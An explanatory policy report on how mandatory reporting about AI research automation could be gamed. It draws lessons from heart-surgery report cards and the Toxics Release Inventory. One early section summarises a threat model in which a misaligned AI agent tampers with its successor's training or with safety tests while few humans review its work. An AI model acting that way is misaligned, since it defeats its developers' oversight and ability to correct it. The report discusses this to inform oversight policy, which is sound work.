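# How mandatory reporting on automated AI research could be gamed or backfire

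## What governments ask AI developers to report about automated research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. During 2026, lawmakers and officials in California and Washington began to propose mandatory reporting on it, which would legally require AI companies to tell a government, the public or both how much of their research is done by AI. Existing laws require related disclosures but not that figure. California collects summaries of the dangers from companies' internal use of their own strongest models, and New York and the European Union ask for related documents. Several newer proposals would require much more.

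Governments have decades of experience requiring hospitals, factories, carmakers, banks and airlines to report on themselves. Some of these organizations have made their reports look better than the facts, some have stopped recording things they would have to report, and an AI company could do either.

### AI research and the automation scale

"AI research" covers a wide range of jobs. O\*NET, the database economists use to split American occupations into tasks, is too vague to help much. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is analysing problems that involve hardware and software. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category covers operations, such as watching a training run and rescuing it when it goes wrong, keeping large clusters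 of chips healthy, and keeping the public service running. Other tasks on the list include writing the code for an experiment, deciding which experiment to run next, and deciding whether a promising project deserves a large share of the company's computing power.

Automating AI research means moving such tasks from people to AI, usually gradually. The Epoch researchers rated each task from 0 to 5. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) labels the same ratings as automation levels AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column below illustrates each level with a single task.

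| Level | Who does the work | Example: keeping a training run healthy |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | People alone | An engineer watches the model's error rate and traces any fault herself |
| AL1, marginal | People, with AI as an occasional convenience | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | People drive and review everything; AI speeds up parts | AI writes a script that charts the error rate; she reads the chart and finds the fault |
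| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; people make the calls and join the pieces | She points AI to a suspect batch of data; it finds the corrupt files and writes a repair; she decides whether to restart |
| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; people supervise, correct and approve | She asks AI to keep the run healthy overnight; it finds and repairs a fault, and she approves the result |
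| AL5, autonomous | AI, with little or no human involvement | AI watches, repairs and restarts runs for weeks, and no engineer checks |

The scale measures independence, which is distinct from acceleration, or how much faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period. A company could reach AL4 on many tasks and see little acceleration if those tasks had not been slowing the work down.

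The Epoch researchers call their ratings "quite subjective". An engineer who approves a repair, for example, might count as "supervising" (AL4) or as "making the calls" (AL3), depending on how closely she looked. The researchers also warn that a list of human tasks may miss what matters if AI starts doing research in ways that people never did. Much of the change is currently at the boundary between AL3 and AL4. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as saying that the share of its research that AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

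### Why governments want to see it

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, was early to ask the US government to measure automated AI research. Its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the White House, gives two main reasons. The first is that if AI does the research, AI systems might improve much faster than their developers can manage safely. People could then lose effective control over AI, and very fast change could destabilise society even if they kept it. The second is that a hostile state or group could steal or imitate an automated researcher and use it to build specialised systems designed for harm, and everyone else would have to make rushed decisions to keep up.

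By late 2026 the concern about control had become more specific. Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, divide automation into three handovers. Companies first let AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do the work, then let other agents review it, and finally let agents decide what research to do and approve the results. They judge that the first handover is nearly complete and the second is well under way, with people reviewing less than 0.01% of what the agents do. They warn that a company cannot be sure an agent has the goals its developers intended, and that an agent with other goals, working inside the research process, could tamper with the training of its successor or with the tests meant to catch the problem. The successor would then be more capable but no better aligned, and it would build the next one.

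It is unclear how likely this is. The argument assumes an agent that has the wrong goals, hides them and has enough access to act on them. Pistillo and colleagues support these premises with separate pieces of evidence, but cite no observed case of the whole cycle. The case for reporting rests on weaker assumptions, because a government has to know who or what is running the research if it wants to write an emergency plan, order a shutdown or limit the pace of development.

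Public model reports, often called "system cards", do not cover how a company organises its research. Companies publish them when they release a model, and each one covers that model, but the organisation of research can change a great deal between releases. Companies do volunteer figures, but Pistillo and colleagues found them sporadic, with each firm choosing its own metrics. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three common metrics, on AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. Voluntary access for outsiders also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative.

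### What the law requires now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in 2026. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature found that the government and the public need mandatory, standardised and objective reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the bargain behind the law, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies get powers to check.

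As enacted, SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

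Incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The California Legislature exempted both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, and it let the Attorney General seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

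The internal-use summary is the closest thing in current law to a report on automated research, but the resemblance is loose. It covers risk, which the company assesses by its own method. A developer at AL3 and a developer at AL5 could submit much the same summary if both had concluded that the risk was low. Because the law requires a summary of "any assessment", a company that assesses less also has less to summarise.

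New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Her office said at the signing that large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

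The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it commit to sending the EU's AI Office a safety and security report on each model by the time they put it on the market, and to updating the report later. The Code carries no fines of its own, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, under which fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the public model reports, the Code's reports are tied to a model's release, so they can miss models that developers use only internally.

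Pistillo and colleagues examined these laws and the main federal bills of mid-2026 and concluded that they largely do not require companies to report specific information about how much research and review they have handed to AI.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force ("SI" for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term) gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Requiring developers to admit auditors may matter more than requiring them to submit information, depending on what the auditors may look at and whom they may tell.

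### What lawmakers and officials propose

Three federal bills were under consideration at the start of December 2026. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who would evaluate the models. Independent verification organisations would do it under Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would set up a licensing scheme that requires developers to get approval before each release.

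The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment, so testing would cover models used for research. It is the only one of the three to address automated research directly. The regulator could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim reads this as a power, in effect, to ban fully automated AI research. The regulator would find that power hard to use without regular figures on automation, so companies would have to report them even where the text is about limits.

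SAFE is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced it in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and most of its provisions would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. Any of the three bills that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna has a separate plan to ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist, place independent auditors inside every frontier lab, and impose criminal penalties on staff who disable logging.

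Outside Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has made disclosure a goal in itself. In September 2026, it and allied organisations asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent evaluation of both AI models and AI development (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group's October framework, which has no legal force, would have companies tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models.

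California may move first. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September, and the Government Operations Agency delivered its recommendations in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include state-set standards, independent testing at every stage of development, emergency shutdown orders, transparency into automated AI research, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Pistillo and colleagues report that the agency recommended mandatory reports similar to the automation-level figures that Anthropic had volunteered. They would go further and ask for the automation level of each task, because a company-wide average can hide one line of research in which AI already leads every step.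 Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

On 7 December, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs may devote to recursive self-improvement. Those labs would file monthly safety reports, subject to independent verification, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The bill is part of a package whose sponsors speak of a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). For a moratorium,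 reports would have to show whether labs are doing this work at all, while a cap requires a reliable figure for the share of computing power they devote to it.

The table sets the terms side by side. A dash stands for a term still unconfirmed.

| Measure and status | Who reports | What, and to whom | How often | Confidentiality | Penalty or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California; in force | Frontier developers; internal-use summaries from large ones only | Internal-use risk summaries and incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services; frameworks, to the public | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Summaries and incident reports exempt from public records law | Up to $1 million per violation |
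| RAISE Act, New York; in effect from 1 January 2027 | Large developers | Safety protocols, to the public; incidents, to the state | Incidents within 72 hours | — | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice; voluntary, since July 2025 | Signatories with the most powerful models | Safety and security model reports, to the AI Office | By market release, then updates | AI Act's confidentiality rules | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act |
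| White House SI Force deadline | Frontier developers | No set report; they must hire outside safety auditors | Once, by 31 December 2026 | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act; revised federal bill | Frontier developers | Evaluations by verification organisations, under a Commerce regulator | — | — | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act; federal bill | Developers of advanced models | Evaluations by verification organisations, under a Commerce regulator | Before each release | — | No release without approval |
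| SAFE AI Act; discussion draft | Frontier developers | Direct testing by government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external deployment | — | Government can block release; liability for harm to third parties |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation framework; advocacy proposal | AI developers | How they use AI to develop new models, to the federal government | — | — | — |
| Government Operations Agency, California; recommendation | AI developers | Automation levels | — | — | Proposed powers to cap self-improvement and order shutdowns |
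| Keeping Human Control of AI Act, California; bill of December 2026 | The five fastest-moving labs | Safety reports, after independent verification | Monthly | — | — |

### Four ways reporting can fail

Any of these duties could produce reports that leave a government no better informed than before, or worse informed. This could happen in four ways.

Strategic reporting is the choice of definitions, categories, timing or wording to make a report look better without changing the facts. For example, the company whose engineer approves an overnight repair can file that work under either AL3 or AL4 with some justification. Which choice looks better depends on the reader. A company subject to a cap would want its research to look like human work, but might want the same research to look automated when it talks to investors.

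In selection, a company does change the facts, by altering which patients, products, models or projects fall under a measure so that the measure looks better. A developer might move its most automated project to a partner firm, or keep it just below the reporting threshold, which is the size, quantity or result at which a duty to report begins. California's December bill has an unusual threshold. If it covers the five fastest-moving labs, a lab near fifth place has a reason to look slow, and perhaps to hold back a release that would reveal its speed.

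Information overload can occur even when companies report in good faith. The recipient gets more reports than it can read and act on, so it misses important ones. Penalties for failing to report make this worse, because cautious lawyers will advise companies to report anything doubtful. A company running tens of thousands of agents can generate doubtful events faster than any state emergency office has the staff to review them.

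Most of what a company knows about its own weaknesses starts as information people share voluntarily, in a blunt message or a memo raising concerns. If such documents can end up in a regulator's file or a lawsuit, people write fewer of them, and the company then knows less. SB 53's exemption from public records law reduces this deterrent somewhat. Stronger protection would require a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who report honestly from some penalties or from having the report used against them.

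The four also differ in how easily an outsider can detect them. An auditor who compares a report with the company's internal records has a fair chance of finding a convenient definition, but can do little about information that employees never wrote down.

### Why pressure spoils a measure

An idea from economics helps explain how reporting requirements can be gamed or backfire. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. Economists had found a stable relation between the quantity of money and other economic variables, but it broke down when central banks tried to steer the economy by it. The popular version of Goodhart's observation, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put into its usual form, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

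A measure tracks what it is meant to measure as long as nobody has much reason to change the measure alone. Suppose the share of code reviewed by people is a good sign of human oversight today, because people review code only when they mean to check it. If a law then penalizes a low share, the easiest way to raise it is to have people click "approve" more often. The share would rise without any increase in oversight, and a regulator who still relied on the old relationship between the two would wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

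Goodhart's law is about the measure going bad. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), showed that harm can follow even when the measure stays perfectly accurate. Take a worker with two tasks and an employer who can measure only one of them. Write t₁ for effort on the measured task, t₂ for effort on the unmeasured one, and C(t₁, t₂) for what the effort costs the worker. The employer pays a bonus α for each unit of t₁. The worker adds effort to each task until the last unit costs exactly what it earns:

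∂C/∂t₁ = α  and  ∂C/∂t₂ = 0

The zero does not mean that the worker neglects the second task. People do some work unpaid, out of interest or professional pride, and the worker carries on until the next unit would be a burden. When the employer raises α, t₁ goes up. To keep the second equation true, t₂ has to move as well, by

dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂ / C₂₂

where C₁₂ is the amount by which more effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂, which is positive, is the rate at which the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If both tasks draw on the same hours and attention, C₁₂ is positive and effort on the unmeasured task falls.

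For example, let C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂, where the last two terms represent the worker's liking for a moderate amount of work. With no bonus, the worker puts ⅔ of a unit into each task. With a bonus of ½, effort on the measured task doubles to 1⅓ and effort on the unmeasured task halves to ⅓. The figures the employer sees are all accurate and have all improved, because they cover only the measured task.

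Holmström and Milgrom then asked how large the bonus should be. If B₁ and B₂ are what an extra unit of each task is worth to the employer, r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where C₁₁ is the first task's counterpart to C₂₂. The numerator is the part that matters here. The employer should subtract from the value of the measured task the value of what the worker gives up elsewhere. In the numerical case, an employer who values the unmeasured task twice as highly as the measured one should pay no bonus at all, however precise the measurement.

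Only the direction of the result applies to AI companies, because a company is not a single worker and fines and caps are cruder than a bonus per unit. The bonus corresponds to the consequences of the reported figure, such as a penalty, a cap on computing power or bad press. The unmeasured task might be reading carefully before approving work, or writing honest internal memos. But C₁₂ can also be negative. If a company must log everything its agents do to file a report, those logs also make it easier for its safety staff to spot trouble, and the duty to report then raises effort on both reporting and safety monitoring.

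## Heart surgeon report cards: choosing patients and recording more illness

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgery patients for each surgeon and hospital. Researchers still disagree about whether this helped patients. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons and hospitals would not look worse for treating the sickest. The adjustment did not stop them from choosing healthier patients. It also meant that hospitals could improve their adjusted rates by recording more illness, because they supplied the data on how ill their patients were.

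The operation was coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage in an artery that feeds the heart. New York's health commissioner had noticed that death rates varied widely between hospitals, and in 1989 the state began collecting clinical details of every bypass operation. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, officials gave the first results to the *New York Times* in 1990 with the hospitals identified by number, and named them a day later. Figures for individual surgeons came out only after a newspaper sued under freedom of information law. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) reports that New York began releasing the surgeons' figures itself in 1992, and that Pennsylvania published death rates for hospitals and surgeons together that November.

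### How a risk-adjusted death rate works

The published figure comes from a short formula:

published rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average death rate

Statisticians calculate the expected deaths by fitting a model to the records of all patients in the state. The model estimates each patient's probability of dying from their age and the illnesses listed on the hospital's form. The sum of those probabilities is the number of deaths expected at an average hospital with the same patients.

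Suppose a hospital operates on 1,000 people and 20 die, an observed rate of 2%, in a state where the average is 2.5%. If the model also predicts 20 deaths, the published rate is 20/20 × 2.5%, or 2.5%. The next year the hospital treats similar patients equally well and again loses 20, but its staff now record every case of lung disease and diabetes. The model therefore predicts 25 deaths, and the published rate falls to 20/25 × 2.5%, or 2%, which makes the hospital look well above average although its care hasn't changed.

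Some of the extra recording is honest. Surgeons had little reason to note a patient's mild lung disease on a state form before 1989, and afterwards they had good reason to. But readers of the published rate cannot tell how much of the rise in recorded illness comes from better notes, exaggeration, or sicker patients.

Green and Wintfeld's *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995) found that the share of bypass patients whom New York hospitals recorded as having chronic obstructive lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% between 1989 and 1991. The share recorded as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. The patients themselves are unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

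The statewide totals suggest how much this could matter. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) reports that New York's actual death rate fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992, a drop of 21%, while the risk-adjusted rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%. The adjusted figures pool all four years, so the formula uses the same state average at both ends, and expected deaths per patient must have risen by about a third to produce the gap between the two drops. In proportional terms, that rise accounts for more than half of the published improvement.

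If a state refits its model every year, expected deaths across the state always add up to actual deaths, so recording more illness only shifts credit from one hospital to another. If it instead fits one model to several years of pooled data, recording more illness also makes the whole state appear to improve.

### Why a surgeon might still refuse a sick patient

In principle, risk adjustment adjusts a surgeon's results to account for difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues explain that it can fall short because the model uses only what is recorded on the form, while the surgeon has examined the patient. For example, two patients may both be recorded as diabetic although one has a much more severe form of the disease. A surgeon who turns that patient away and treats the other is still judged against the expected risk of an average diabetic.

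Each surgeon does so few operations that one death can move their published death rate from better than average to worse. If a report covers 100 of a surgeon's operations on patients of average risk, and the state average is 2.5%, then two deaths give a published rate of 2% and three give 3%. A surgeon who fears for their reputation will therefore avoid high-risk patients, even if the risk-adjustment model is right on average. Weaker surgeons may have another reason to avoid very ill patients, because skill probably matters most with them. If weaker surgeons operate only on healthier patients, their results will be hard to tell from those of the best surgeons.

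In a survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), which Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. Among cardiologists, 59% said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York survey with a better comparison. In it, 66% of surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose outcome the state did not publish. Still, surgeons who resented the reports had a reason to tell researchers that the reports did harm.

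### What happened to the sicker patients

Dranove and colleagues looked for the effect in Medicare claims for people over 65 across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states.

Surgeons can choose their bypass patients, since most bypass operations are planned. To avoid this selection, the researchers followed 1.77 million heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because these patients usually go to the nearest hospital as emergencies. They measured how ill each patient was by what Medicare had spent on that person's hospital care in the previous year, which surgeons could not change by filling in a state form differently.

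Between 1990 and 1994, spending on bypass patients in the year before surgery fell by 7% in the two report-card states and barely changed in other states. Spending on heart attack patients in the year before the heart attack rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% in the others. Surgeons in the report-card states were operating on healthier people, although the people having heart attacks there had not become healthier.

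The table gives the estimated effect of report cards, in percentage points, over the year after a heart attack. "Sicker" patients are those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. Angioplasty, the main alternative to bypass surgery, opens the artery from inside with a small balloon.

| In the year after a heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
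| Had bypass surgery | +0.81 | +0.16 (close to zero) |
| Had angioplasty | −1.73 (uncertain) | −1.50 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.20 | +2.07 |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.15 (uncertain) | +0.40 |
| Died | +0.37 (uncertain) | +0.35 (uncertain) |

Healthier patients had more operations and gained very little. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, waited longer for treatment and returned to hospital more often. Deaths among them rose clearly only when the researchers treated 1993 as the start of the effect in both states. The one real benefit was that more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in their first few years.

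For every hundred sicker patients, there were about 1.5 fewer angioplasties but about two more readmissions for heart failure, so the missing procedures cannot account for all of the harm. The researchers point to delays and to changes in care that are missing from billing records. Only two states in the study had report cards, so anything else that changed in either one could be mistaken for an effect of the reports. The main pattern held when the researchers compared those two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, but the rise in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant.

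Some patients whom New York surgeons turned down may have gone to other states for surgery. Omoigui and colleagues (1996) studied 9,442 bypass operations at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. Among patients from New York, 47.6% had severe symptoms, compared with 42.7% of those from Ohio. The New Yorkers' death rate was 5.2%, compared with 2.9% for Ohioans and 3.1% for people from other states. There was no such gap in death rates between 1980 and 1988, before New York collected its figures. The timing is consistent with New York surgeons avoiding high-risk patients, but all the patients studied came to a single famous hospital, and the study could not show that a New York surgeon had refused any of them.

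### The evidence that patients gained

Using New York's own data, Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported the 41% fall in risk-adjusted deaths and took it as a sign of better care. They divided the state's providers into three groups by initial death rate. Risk-adjusted mortality fell from 2.72% to 2.19% in the group with the lowest initial rate, from 4.24% to 2.51% in the middle group, and from 7.12% to 2.77% in the group with the highest, while the number of operations in each group changed little. Part of the worst group's improvement was probably due to luck, since providers with an unusually bad first year tend to have a more ordinary one next. Luck cannot explain the best group's improvement, because the same effect should have raised its death rate.

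Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* that, from 1987 to 1992, deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationwide. Recording more illness cannot explain these results, because this main comparison did not adjust deaths for illness. They also looked for signs that patients were losing access to surgery and found none. The share of elderly New Yorkers who left the state for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and heart attack patients in New York became more likely to get a bypass. They caution, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, that the results cover only people aged 65 or older and stop at the end of 1992.

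A plausible explanation for the improvement in care is that the data prompted many hospitals to improve their heart surgery programmes, as Mark Chassin, a former New York health commissioner, argued in 2002. Patients do not seem to have forced hospitals to improve by going elsewhere. Jha and Epstein (2006) studied the system from 1989 to 2002 and, as MDedge reported, found that neither good nor bad ratings changed hospitals' market share. However, surgeons with poor ratings were more likely to retire or stop practising.

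*Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) separated two reasons a surgeon might respond to Pennsylvania's report cards. The reports could change demand for a surgeon's services, which gave surgeons a financial reason to improve. They also showed surgeons how they compared with their colleagues, which was new information that could matter to them even if no patient acted on it. The paper estimated that surgeons' response to this information was four times as large as their response to profit.

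If report cards work mainly through professional pride, publication may add little to private feedback. Guru and colleagues (2006), whose study is among those Campanella and colleagues collected, examined bypass surgery in Ontario. Risk-adjusted deaths fell by 29% between the years with no reporting and the years in which hospitals received their results confidentially. Deaths fell no further when Ontario made the results public. The easiest improvements may have come first anyway, so this is only suggestive evidence about the effect of publication.

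### Why the studies disagree

Peterson and Dranove reached different conclusions, but both found that heart attack patients in New York became more likely to have a bypass. Peterson and colleagues reported the average and saw no loss of access. Dranove and colleagues separated patients by how sick they were and found that the whole increase had gone to healthier patients. The overall rate can therefore rise with no increase for the sicker patients critics worry about most. Similarly, those who leave the state for surgery can be sicker than before even if fewer patients leave.

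The larger disagreement is over which patients to count. When Dranove and colleagues counted only people who had bypass surgery, as earlier researchers had, they also found that report cards appeared to cut deaths within a year by about one percentage point. When they counted everyone who had a heart attack, the benefit disappeared. A surgeon who declines a dying patient raises the survival rate of bypass patients without helping people with heart disease survive.

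Comparing death rates between states with and without public reporting can mislead when their patients differ. In a study by Moscucci and colleagues (2005), summarised by Campanella and colleagues, 0.83% of New York's angioplasty patients from 1998 to 2000 died in hospital, compared with 1.54% in Michigan, which did not require public reporting. The difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for patients' other illnesses. New York's doctors were treating healthier patients, which may or may not have been because of the reports.

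Selection probably does not account for all of New York's early progress. Dranove and colleagues attribute only about a 4% to 5% fall in bypass patients' illness, as measured from billing records, to report cards. That seems small compared with the one-third drop in the death rate, unless surgeons were selecting on things that billing records miss. Timing may also help reconcile the findings. Peterson's data end in 1992, the year New York began to release surgeons' names with their rates, and Dranove's estimates of selection are larger when the effect is dated from 1993. Hospitals may have improved first, when the reports named only hospitals, and surgeons may have become choosier about patients once the reports named surgeons too.

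### Leaving the sickest patients out of the count

Doctors faced the most pressure to refuse treatment to heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly cannot pump enough blood, because many of these patients die even with good care. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support in Patients with Cardiogenic Shock* (2019) cites evidence that they were less likely to get an angioplasty in states with public reporting.

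In 2006 New York began excluding patients in shock from its published death rates. Leivaditis and colleagues report that such exclusions were associated with less avoidance of risky cases, although other high-risk groups may still go without treatment they need. Excluding a condition also creates a stronger incentive to record it than adjusting for it does. Recording lung disease adds a fraction of a death to the expected total, whereas recording shock in a patient who died removes that death from the count. A state that excludes these patients therefore has to check that they really were in shock.

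Reviewers have become fairly positive about public reporting overall. Campanella and colleagues found 27 studies of its effect on patients, in heart surgery and other fields, and pooled the ten with usable data on deaths. Public reporting was associated with a 15% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%). The ten studies varied a great deal, a limitation that Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, also stress. More than half of the 27 compared the same hospitals before and after reporting began, which makes it hard to separate the effect of reporting from a decline in deaths that was happening anyway.

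In a narrative review from August 2026, Leivaditis and colleagues describe the gains as "modest but meaningful" and risk aversion as the most consistently documented harm. They did not formally assess each study's risk of bias, so the review does not settle the dispute over denominators. The evidence that surgeons select healthier patients is stronger than the evidence that this selection leads to more deaths.

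### From patients to projects

Dranove and colleagues suggested reporting on everyone who has an illness, not only those who receive an operation. Surgeons cannot improve such a figure by turning people away. A developer that chooses which projects and models to count is like a surgeon choosing patients, so the equivalent for AI companies would be to count all of a developer's research.

The remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Heart attack patients appear in Medicare's records whether or not a surgeon accepts them, so the researchers could find the people who had been left out. A research project that a developer leaves out of its report may appear only in the developer's own records. Risk adjustment would have the same problem, because a regulator that excused a high automation level on work that posed little danger would usually have to rely on the developer's description of the danger,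 much as New York relied on hospitals to report how ill their patients were.

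## The Toxics Release Inventory: thresholds and changes of counting method

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public record of the toxic chemicals that American factories, power plants and mines release each year. Each facility reports its own figures, which are often estimates. Manufacturers' reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. Much of the fall was real, but a facility could also report less by changing how it counted, or leave the record altogether by using slightly less of a chemical and falling below the reporting threshold.

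Congress created the inventory in 1986, two years after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes it as a last-minute addition to a law on emergency planning. Neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest, because the new reporting requirement did not limit releases and most of them were legal. According to *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer), the theory was that neighbours could press companies for cuts if they knew as much about the releases as the companies did.

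### Who reports, and how they estimate

Under EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026), a plant must report if it belongs to a listed industry, employs the equivalent of at least ten full-time workers and exceeds the threshold for a listed chemical during the calendar year. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds if the plant makes the chemical or processes it into a product, and 10,000 pounds if it uses the chemical in another way, such as to clean equipment. The thresholds are far lower for chemicals of special concern, down to a tenth of a gram for dioxins. More than 21,000 facilities reported for 2024, according to EPA (2025).

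The thresholds apply to how much of a chemical a plant handles, although the public mainly wants to know how much it releases. A plant that uses 9,500 pounds of an ordinary solvent and lets all of it evaporate doesn't have to report. EPA also applies the thresholds separately to each chemical and each kind of activity. In one EPA example, a plant processes 20,000 pounds of a chemical and uses another 6,000 pounds in other ways, but doesn't have to report because neither amount exceeds the threshold for that activity.

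Plants that report must use any suitable monitoring data they already have, and otherwise make "reasonable estimates". They don't have to install new monitors. One common method is a mass balance, which starts with the amount the plant bought and subtracts what left in products and waste. Another is an emission factor, a standard rate of release for a given type of equipment or amount of material.

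Suppose a plant buys 50,000 pounds of solvent, ships 46,000 pounds in its products and sends 1,500 pounds away as waste. It would report the remaining 2,500 pounds as air emissions if it used a mass balance, but only 1,500 pounds if it used a published emission factor of 3%. Switching to the emission factor would therefore cut its reported emissions by 40% with no change in its operations. The switch might be honest, since a 2% error in the purchase records would shift the mass balance by 1,000 pounds.

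EPA makes each plant report a code for its main estimation method, but the code covers only the method behind the largest part of the estimate. A plant that bases 40% of a figure on periodic tests and a smaller share on each of two kinds of calculation would report the whole figure as based on monitoring. EPA doesn't require plants to recalculate earlier years when they adopt a new technique, so a downward trend can combine earlier figures from one method with later figures from another.

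### Reductions on paper

Environmental groups doubted the early figures. The Citizens Fund examined the 50 facilities with the largest reported reductions between 1988 and 1989 and found that only 13 could cite investment in preventing or controlling pollution. The National Wildlife Federation titled its August 1990 report *Phantom Reductions*.

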